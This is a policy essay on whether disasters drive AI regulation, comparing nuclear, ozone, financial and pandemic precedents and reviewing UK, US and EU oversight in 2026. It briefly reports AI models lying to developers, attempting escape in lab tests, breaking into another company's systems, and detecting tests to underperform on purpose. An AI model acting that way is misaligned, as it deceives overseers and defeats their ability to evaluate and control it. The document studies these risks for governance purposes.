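The American government acted against swine flu in expectation of an epidemic that never came. A government that waits for a disaster avoids that embarrassment, and some people who build AI expect governments to wait. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the chief executive of a leading AI company told him that governments would not step in effectively until after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Gardels writes in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that the executive considered such a disaster the best case, because otherwise a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe would come later.

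NDTV reported that Russell, speaking for himself, said much the same at a summit in New Delhi. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, thinks it is only a matter of time before AI causes its own Chernobyl. These are forecasts, not recommendations. But anyone who believes that nothing can change before a disaster has little reason to try, and can easily end up relying on a disaster to bring change.

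### What a crisis can change

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, makes the most careful case for expecting progress after a crisis. It argues that binding international rules on the most advanced AI are close to impossible in normal conditions. China will not accept inspectors who need access to confidential model weights, and the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology. Regulators are also short of money. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

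A crisis can break this deadlock even if nobody's judgment improves. Politicians have to decide quickly, and those who would normally block an agreement may find it too damaging to be seen doing so. But Wilkinson and colleagues warn that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance", though they have often produced "governance of some kind". Unprepared countries may have to live with rules that others wrote in a hurry.

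They therefore want governments to prepare for a crisis now. Diplomats would draft treaties in separate parts and later choose those that fit the emergency. The campaign against HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, is a precedent, because an American-led draft had been ready for years when countries adopted limits at Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. AI safety institutes would get formal duties in an emergency. Governments would get temporary powers that start under conditions fixed in advance and remain subject to the courts. Companies would build in ways to shut their systems down, and rival governments would set up hotlines like the one between Moscow and Washington.

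Wilkinson and colleagues call this approach "explicitly second-best", and it is much better than waiting. Its weakness is that governments that cannot yet agree on AI rules would have to agree on a draft now. The proposed solution is to settle the scope and wording first and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until later. But the Baruch Plan failed on those questions, and a crisis may leave only a few weeks to answer them.

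### Kingdon's policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why some crises change policy and others don't. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. People come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of an accident or an alarming statistic. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The political mood shifts with elections, public opinion and the strength of lobby groups.

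A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable mood coincide. It soon closes, because attention moves on or opponents recover. Someone also has to connect the three, a role Kingdon gave to what he called policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and reputation in a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. The 1938 drug law fits the model well, since reformers had been pushing for a stronger law for four years when Elixir Sulfanilamide began killing people.

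On this view, a disaster supplies only one of the three ingredients. The model also explains why a crisis can produce the wrong response, because the solution that is ready may belong to a different problem. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to justify a war, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks.

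Kingdon's model is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. If a reform fails, one can always say that the window was never open. He also studied a single government, whereas a treaty needs windows to open in many countries at about the same time.

### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is a good test of these ideas because three accidents with the same technology had very different results. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission blamed poor training and a complacent regulator as well as faulty equipment, and the regulator then demanded better training and emergency plans.

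The power companies also created their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which visits every American plant and lets the companies compare results. They had a selfish reason to cooperate, since one more accident at a badly run plant might have turned the public against all of them.

Other governments asked for reports and sent observers, but they signed no treaty. The accident had harmed nobody abroad, and the Americans could correct its causes themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world body for nuclear cooperation, began sending safety teams to foreign plants in the early 1980s, but only when a government invited them.

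Chernobyl was different because its fallout crossed borders. A reactor at the plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's board asked for two treaties. Experts from 62 countries met to draft them from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Countries adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to warn others about an accident whose radiation could reach them. It took effect a month after adoption and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

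The experts could work this fast because much of the text already existed in some form. Nordic countries had signed an emergency aid agreement in 1963, and the IAEA had sent its members model agreements in 1967. The IAEA published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and, the following January, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which grew out of a 1982 meeting of experts. The board told the treaty drafters to take both sets of guidelines into account, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). Governments had had more than a year to turn this advice into binding rules and had not done so. Hungary's delegate, in the IAEA's record of the debate, found it sad that the world had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus.

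The legal scholar Peter D. Cameron (1988) called the two conventions "a considerable achievement", and I agree given that they took only five months, but they dealt with the easiest part of the problem. The second sets out how a country can ask for help after an accident. Neither required anyone to build or run a safer reactor, and the last reactor at Chernobyl kept running until December 2000. Countries did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies mainly on them to report on their own plants and question one another's reports.

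In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but this time the IAEA's members adopted a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have pressed countries to upgrade old plants. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration without legal force.

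After Fukushima, governments did much more at home than internationally. Japan created a new nuclear regulator, and Germany decided to close all its reactors. Governments had less reason to agree on new international rules because most of the contamination on land was in Japan and rules on warning other countries already existed. Those with old plants also did not want to pay for the upgrades. The IAEA was at least as capable in 2011 as in 1986, so governments' interests seem to have determined how much they would accept, even if having a prepared institution determined how fast they could act after Chernobyl.

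### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and the UN's environment programme started international talks. In March 1985 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs. Two months later three British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

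The link between the ozone hole and the Montreal agreement was less direct than it looks. When the diplomats met in Montreal, scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks. Within weeks of the signing, research flights over Antarctica produced strong evidence that CFCs were responsible, which helped to justify much deeper cuts.

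Substitutes for CFCs were only partly ready when the treaty was agreed, although some accounts say that industry already had profitable ones. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped resisting international limits and supported them in 1986, but it expected substitutes to take about five years. It had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty to national laws, since a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. It agreed to stop making CFCs only in March 1988, after the treaty.

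The Montreal Protocol has lasted because its members could easily strengthen it. Panels of scientists and engineers report to them regularly, and members can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, without every country having to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. Every country has now ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

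### Banks, computers and viruses

The financial crisis of 2007–08 began with bad American mortgages and froze credit in all the large economies at once. Each government needed the others to act, and central banks already had emergency powers. The G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. New international standards, called Basel III, required banks to hold more capital against losses. Regulators began to score the largest banks by how much damage their failure would do, and a bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Wilkinson and colleagues consider this response the most successful of their cases, though they note that poorer countries suffered from the crisis and had little say in the new rules.

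The Basel standards have no legal force until each country adopts them, and some post-crisis rules were soon loosened. Until 2018, United States banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest ones. Congress then raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve listed lighter rules and weak supervision among the reasons.

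Smaller shocks have also led to new institutions. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released a self-copying program that halted about a tenth of the early internet in less than a day. The first computer emergency response team followed, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026). In May 2017 the WannaCry program infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, although Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues say that little changed internationally because no world body was responsible for handling such attacks.

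Covid-19 did far more harm than any of these events. Officially reported deaths exceed 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Scientists produced vaccines within a year, partly because they had already been studying related viruses, but governments competed for doses and argued about where the virus had come from. The World Health Organization (WHO) could advise governments but not compel them. Its members decided in December 2021 to negotiate an agreement on pandemics and adopted one in May 2025, without the United States. They postponed agreement on the most disputed part, which covers how countries would share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines developed from them.

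The much smaller outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, had arguably led to more reform. WHO members had asked for new international health regulations in 1995, but made slow progress until SARS spread from China in 2003. Two years later they adopted binding rules on reporting outbreaks. Despite these rules, many governments did little for weeks after the WHO declared an emergency in 2020.

### Five conditions

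A disaster seems more likely to lead to an international agreement when a competent body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a remedy is ready. The table rates the main cases on these five conditions. The ratings are rough, and another reader might change several of them.

| Event | Existing body | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Shared interests | Ready remedy | International result |
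|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No treaty |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Voluntary plan |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Binding cuts in about two years |
| Financial crisis | Yes | Mostly | Yes | For a time | Partly | Standards without legal force |
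| Covid-19 | Yes, but weak | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Incomplete agreement after five years |

A relevant body already existed in all six cases, so that condition cannot explain why the results differed. Shared interests match the results most closely, but they are also the easiest condition to identify with hindsight, because people tend to infer from a treaty that the governments wanted it. Six cases are too few to test five conditions. All six are also famous, and a fair test would include disasters that governments forgot.

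The number of deaths did not determine the strength of the response. Covid-19 killed millions, and the agreement that followed is unfinished. Governments adopted the ozone treaty before anyone could identify a victim of the ozone hole. These cases cast doubt on the expectation that a big enough disaster will force governments to cooperate.

To be effective, a rule also has to keep working after public attention moves on. The ozone treaty and the American nuclear inspectorate did so because they had regular meetings, a steady supply of evidence and members with their own reasons to comply. The American banking rules had powerful opponents who remained active after the public lost interest.

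### Would people recognise a warning about AI?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is callous to hope for a warning shot, and also mistaken, because an event only warns people who already understand what it could mean. Suppose an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment causes several thousand deaths in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Even those who accept the finding may disagree about whether it is relevant to more advanced AI.

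The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 shows how a warning can work. It shocked some people into changing careers, because they had firmly believed that no computer would soon talk like that and had already thought about what it would mean if one did. The campaigners conclude that they should do the same patient work of persuasion whether or not a disaster is coming. This is mostly right, but if policy changes in sudden bursts, as Kingdon thought, they should also spend some time preparing things that are useful only during a burst, such as draft laws and a list of officials to call.

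Near misses are even harder to interpret than disasters, because one engineer may conclude that everyone was lucky and another that the safeguards worked. Yudkowsky and Soares complained in August 2025 that AI models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that the world had responded with "a collective shrug". They expected each more serious attempt to seem like old news. That is no longer true of the industry, at least. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Gardels reports that Russell said the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind wanted to stop if everyone else would.

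Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that any AI disaster people could survive and study would probably come from a fairly weak system. Its developers could then say that the system failed because it was too stupid, and that they should build a smarter one.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

Researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence have turned these worries into eight tests for a useful warning shot:

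- **Likely:** it has a reasonable chance of happening at all.
- **Timely:** it happens while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- **Visceral:** people feel its effects or find them shocking.
- **Sudden:** it happens fast enough that people do not gradually get used to it.
- **Unexpected:** it contradicts what people believed before.
- **Attributable:** people blame AI for it.
- **Hostile in effect:** it makes people want less AI development, not more.
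- **Answerable:** a suitable policy is ready, with people in a position to promote it.

A pandemic that someone started with help from AI would pass several of these tests. It is plausible, because AI systems can already give some help to people who lack the skills to work with dangerous germs. It would be horrifying and sudden, and few people would have expected it. It is less clear whether it would come in time, because a government in the middle of a pandemic might be too busy to deal with AI while companies went on improving their models.

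Attribution would be a serious obstacle. Scientists still disagree about the origins of Covid-19 and the 1918 flu. Even if investigators found the laboratory, the germ might carry no sign that AI had helped to design it. An AI company could search its records for the conversations, but it might have deleted them or want to hide them. A careful attacker could spread the questions over several accounts, or use a model on a private computer that sends no records to anyone.

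The public reaction might also favour AI. Doctors would probably use it to design vaccines and track the disease, and companies would offer it as a defence against the next attack. Governments might buy masks, improve ventilation and check orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would be sensible, but they would not slow the development of more powerful AI.

Covid-19 is a reason to doubt that governments would control even the suspected cause of a disaster. Some biologists had warned for years about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious in order to study them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the mere possibility of a laboratory leak should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few scientists perform. Yet in August 2025 they found such research continuing around the world with few restrictions, although the United States was moving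 to stop funding it. The dispute about the origin of Covid-19 may have made agreement harder, because people's views on the research began to follow their politics.

A blackout of the kind Hinton fears would be easier to notice but might have a similar effect. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and most people elsewhere soon forgot it. In 2021 hackers attacked the American company Colonial Pipeline. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the queues for petrol made the attack famous. If AI carried out the next such attack, its developers could argue that defenders needed better AI too.

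### The case for a strong reaction

The pseudonymous writer lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, expects a much harsher response if a laboratory causes a major disaster. The writer considers Covid-19 a poor comparison because people regard pandemics as natural and have nobody obvious to punish. If millions of deaths were plainly the fault of a large technology company, lc argues, politicians would compete to condemn it. The writer thinks a better comparison is Three Mile Island, after which opponents of nuclear power won rules so costly that new plants no longer made economic sense. But lc doubts that the AI rules would be wise, and expects something like the American response to 11 September 2001, which included new security agencies and a war in the wrong country.

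Blame seems to matter, and an AI disaster with an obvious culprit would have a clear cause and a target for public anger, which Covid-19 lacked. AI rules might also be easier to enforce than rules for many other technologies, as long as the most dangerous systems need huge, expensive computing centres. A government can find such centres but would struggle to control a program that runs on an old laptop.

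American orders for new reactors had already collapsed before Three Mile Island, which weakens the nuclear example. The new rules applied to power stations and not to nuclear weapons, which the government went on building. If AI followed this pattern, the public might face strict limits while armed forces and their contractors continued to develop it.

Commenting on the post, Rob Bensinger, who shares the author's worries about AI, objected that its title was too confident, since a disaster might delay dangerous AI or bring it sooner. He also doubted that one shock could move the world from handling the problem very badly to handling it well. If a shock seemed to do so, he thought, the world must already have been close to success. Chernobyl supports this view, since governments already had most of the treaty text before the explosion.

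The post's author also thinks a disaster of this kind is unlikely, which matters more than the prediction. The author reasons that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) that could kill millions could probably kill everyone.

### If the first disaster is the last

Disasters can lead to rules only if enough people and institutions survive to write them. A long record of learning from accidents is therefore weak evidence that societies could correct a technology whose first big accident might leave them unable to recover.

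A plan to act after the first major disaster succeeds only if the disaster leaves society able to respond (probability *w*) and governments then adopt rules that work (probability *s*), so its chance of success is *w* × *s*. If, to use invented numbers, *w* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.5, the plan succeeds 40% of the time. If draft treaties, trained inspectors and hotlines raise *s* to 0.9, the figure rises to 72%. Even perfect preparation cannot raise it above 80%, because in the other 20% of cases the disaster leaves society unable to respond.

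*w* could plausibly be close to 1 for AI, because weak systems come before strong ones and careless people will use them, which should cause many small accidents before a fatal one. These accidents help only if people learn the right lesson from them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could work out the probable causes and correct them, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers mostly cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to its cause, and often retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. A system that seems safe after this retraining may still fail when it becomes more capable, so *w* probably falls the longer the first serious warning takes to arrive.

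The executive who spoke to Russell left out the possibility of acting before any disaster. He was right that a disaster people can recover from is better than one they cannot, but nobody can choose which comes first. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, is the best precedent for acting early, because a measurement alarmed governments. They could similarly agree in advance that certain AI test results would trigger their emergency measures before anyone had died. Ozone was an easier case, since a few companies made most of the CFCs and the largest of them had accepted limits, but the treaty still came thirteen years after the first scientific warning.

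## Whether governments can respond to dangerous AI now

Governments took thirteen years to agree on the ozone treaty. That would be far too long for AI, because a leading company may release several new models in a year. To act in time, a government must see a danger, understand it, decide what to do and make companies comply. As of December 2026, the British government probably understands advanced AI better than any other, but it has almost no legal power over developers. The European Union has that power, though it has held the strongest part for only four months. The United States could act against most of the leading companies, but has so far preferred to accept their promises.

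### Seeing the danger

Lucy Deane could see the dust when she walked into an asbestos factory, but an official cannot learn what a model can do by walking through a data centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. The leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than any they sell. Outside scientists cannot build their own to check, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. American officials learned of the recent weaknesses in cryptography because the companies chose to tell them.

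In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging AI developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and its rules were still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, but outsiders need to know what the reviewers look for and whether the reviewers can object to a release. A review before release also comes too late for a danger that arises while a company is still training a model or using it internally.

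Liu uses the term "observational lag" for the delay before anyone in government can see a change. In Liu's example, warehouse robots take over the carrying while people go on picking and packing. Everybody still has a job, so the unemployment figures do not change, even if the work has become faster or the hours shorter. Counting robots doesn't help much either. Manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024, but this figure does not show which tasks the robots took over or whether they run on general AI models.

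Liu would make large users of such robots report the model version, the site, the tasks affected, the robots' operating hours and any changes to the workforce. Officials could then set a threshold for review in advance. In Liu's example, they would open a review if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu says no evidence supports these numbers, but even a rough threshold would be useful because officials could spend less time arguing about whether a change was big enough to investigate.

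### Understanding it

A government with full access to a model may still misjudge it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently or perform below their ability.

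An AI official is in a harder position than Frances Kelsey was. She asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company did not have it, but scientists knew roughly what such evidence would look like. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often must give numerical assurances of safety, but computer scientists cannot yet give one that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. An official who refuses to approve a model without such an assurance might never approve anything.

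Britain has made the most serious attempt to build expertise. Its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that tests leading systems before their release. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. DSIT also calls it the leading body of its kind in any government, which is plausible, but the department is judging its own work. DSIT's research plans allocate the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over those four years, this would raise the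 annual budget to £90 million.

The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. It found that two recent open models performed about as well as the best closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the pattern holds, a government that restricts a dangerous closed model gains perhaps half a year before something similar is available to everyone, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

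Building expertise can also make a government dependent on AI companies in a new way. Britain is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for their models. The offer is welcome because the scientists need the best models, but the government also tests these companies' products and may one day have to restrict them. American drug companies also help fund their regulator, the FDA, but the law requires them to pay its fees, whereas an AI company could stop offering credits.

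The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of NIST, the agency that ran the cryptography contest. Congress allowed the center up to $10 million in 2024, much less than the British budget, and it too tests models by agreement with their developers. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also administer laws and promote the industry.

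### Deciding

Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Existing rules can also miss new ways of improving AI. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it do more computing each time it answers a question. That computing does not count towards the training threshold, so a model could become more dangerous without coming under stricter rules.

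The EU's handling of its AI Act shows that the speed of a decision depends on its content. The Act generally applies from August 2026, but in July legislators postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. The duties for uses such as hiring and education will start in December 2027, sixteen months late. Those for AI built into products already covered by safety laws, such as machinery, will start in August 2028, a year late and more than seven years after the Commission proposed the Act.

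The EU passed the postponement less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, much less time than it had taken to write the rules. Legislators had a reasonable justification, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models stayed in place.

A government may also see a problem clearly but have no office responsible for dealing with it. Liu calls this "institutional lag". Labour agencies deal with jobs and employers, but a robot may take over a few tasks within a job. Competition agencies usually look at one market at a time, but one company may make a warehouse robot, another the model that controls it, and a third the software that fits it into the warehouse. If a worker is hurt, each company can blame the others. Liu wants the law to give every company duties that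 match what it controls.

The United States has assigned AI to a new White House task force, called the Super Intelligence Force because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it. It has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That is quick, but the title of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) indicates that one of the task force's purposes is to prevent too much regulation. Its members may still recommend strict rules, but they have started by assuming that such rules are one of the dangers.

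### Enforcing

| Body | Resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | None of its own |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can fine developers and restrict their models |

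Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make developers of general-purpose models hand over documents and submit to tests. It can order them to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A company that expected to earn more than that by releasing a dangerous model early might decide to pay the fine, so the power to withdraw the model matters more than the power to fine.

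These powers would pass Liu's strict test as soon as the Commission used them. Their main limit is geographical. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company in California from training it, and a market ban would not keep out a model that had escaped its developer's control. By December 2025 more than two dozen companies had agreed to cooperate, at least formally, by signing the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Meta had not signed, but it must still obey the Act.

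Britain and the United States have given their institutes no comparable powers. American enforcement comes mostly from general laws on fraud, negligence and national security, and from the states. In January 2026, California began requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. These rules are a useful way to get information, but the fines are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

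One study scores 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several companies' own safety policies, on how well they cover 29 kinds of AI risk. An instrument gets 0 if it omits a risk, 1 if it only mentions the risk, 2 if it contains some measures to reduce it and 3 if it also provides for enforcement. The 609 scores average 0.64. Only 2% are 3s, and nearly all of those belong to two EU laws.

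The average makes coverage look worse than it is. Suppose that each of the 29 risks had one excellent law of its own, with a score of 3, and that the other 20 instruments didn't address it. Every risk would be fully covered, but the average would be only 3/21, or about 0.14. A specialised law lowers the average because it scores zero on the risks it leaves to other laws. The researcher also scored wording rather than results, so a rule gets the same score whether officials enforce it well or never use it. One person chose the instruments and assigned the scores, before the White House Accord and before the Commission's new powers took effect.

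Two of the study's other findings are more worrying. First, eleven kinds of risk get almost no coverage from any of the 21 instruments, which specialisation can't explain. These include AI systems that deceive their developers and the lack of a plan for coordinating governments in a crisis. Second, Anthropic's voluntary policy scores an average of 2.3 on keeping AI under human control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act, but it scores only 0.3 on economic and systemic risks. Google DeepMind's policy scores zero on those risks. Companies seem to write detailed rules for dangers that would also hurt their own business, but leave out dangers that come from their success, such as lost jobs and concentrated markets.

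Even successful enforcement may do little for people who have already been harmed. Liu's third delay, "distributive lag", is the time before help reaches them. Unemployment benefits usually start after someone loses a job, so they don't help a worker whose hours and pay have slowly shrunk. Liu proposes funds that pay out automatically. Liu does not measure any of the three delays, and this part of the argument applies better to gradual harm than to a sudden catastrophe, after which there may be nobody to compensate. But separating the delays could help governments find out where they lose the most time, which they could not learn from a single figure for regulatory lag.

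### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai, who had expected all of humanity to unite against a great enough danger, signed for Google. The other five companies were Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which official statements now list under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

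The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
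- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. "Morally binding" is an odd phrase from a president, who has more enforcement power than almost anyone alive and, unlike a pope, chose to rely on moral obligation when he didn't have to.

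At first the companies had no deadlines. On 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for their technical controls by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold the board meetings by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Berg's appeal to biologists worked partly because everyone could see who had complied, and these dates make compliance with the accord somewhat easier to see too.

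The terms of the audits are weaker than the deadlines. Each company picks and pays its own auditor, and must hire one a month before its minimum standards are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The audits may also end up checking only paperwork. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) reviewed 130 studies and concluded that AI oversight relies too much on checklists completed after the fact, and that its procedures are more mature than the science behind them. An auditor can confirm that a company ran all its tests without knowing whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

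Supporters can answer that the accord prepares the ground for a law. Its text leaves open turning the measures into regulations later, which legislators would find easier once the companies had auditors and board committees. A public promise can also have some legal force. The FTC has often acted against companies that broke their published privacy promises, on the ground that they had deceived their customers, and it could try the same with safety promises.

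The accord might equally become a reason not to legislate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If politicians agree with Sacks, the accord could lower the chance that Congress legislates. In the earlier calculation, even a small fall in that chance can outweigh the direct benefit of a modest safeguard.

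### Guardrails and a compact

No national measure can bind developers in another country, so governments also need to deal with one another. The American position changed substantially during 2026. At a summit in India in February, the head of the American delegation spoke of rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended hotlines similar to this channel.

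Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither side gave details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

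Both leaders have told the public that the danger is real, and companies in their two countries make nearly all of the most capable models. That makes it a little harder for either government to justify refusing to act by saying that the other doesn't care. But the statements are weak evidence of agreement, because the leaders might well have said the same things if they had agreed on nothing. The incident channel could be more useful, since it can help before the two governments agree on any rules. Its first real test would come when one of them had to report something embarrassing.

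Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants instead to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On 30 November he called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before, so the country's main experts on the subject could at least reach the prime minister.

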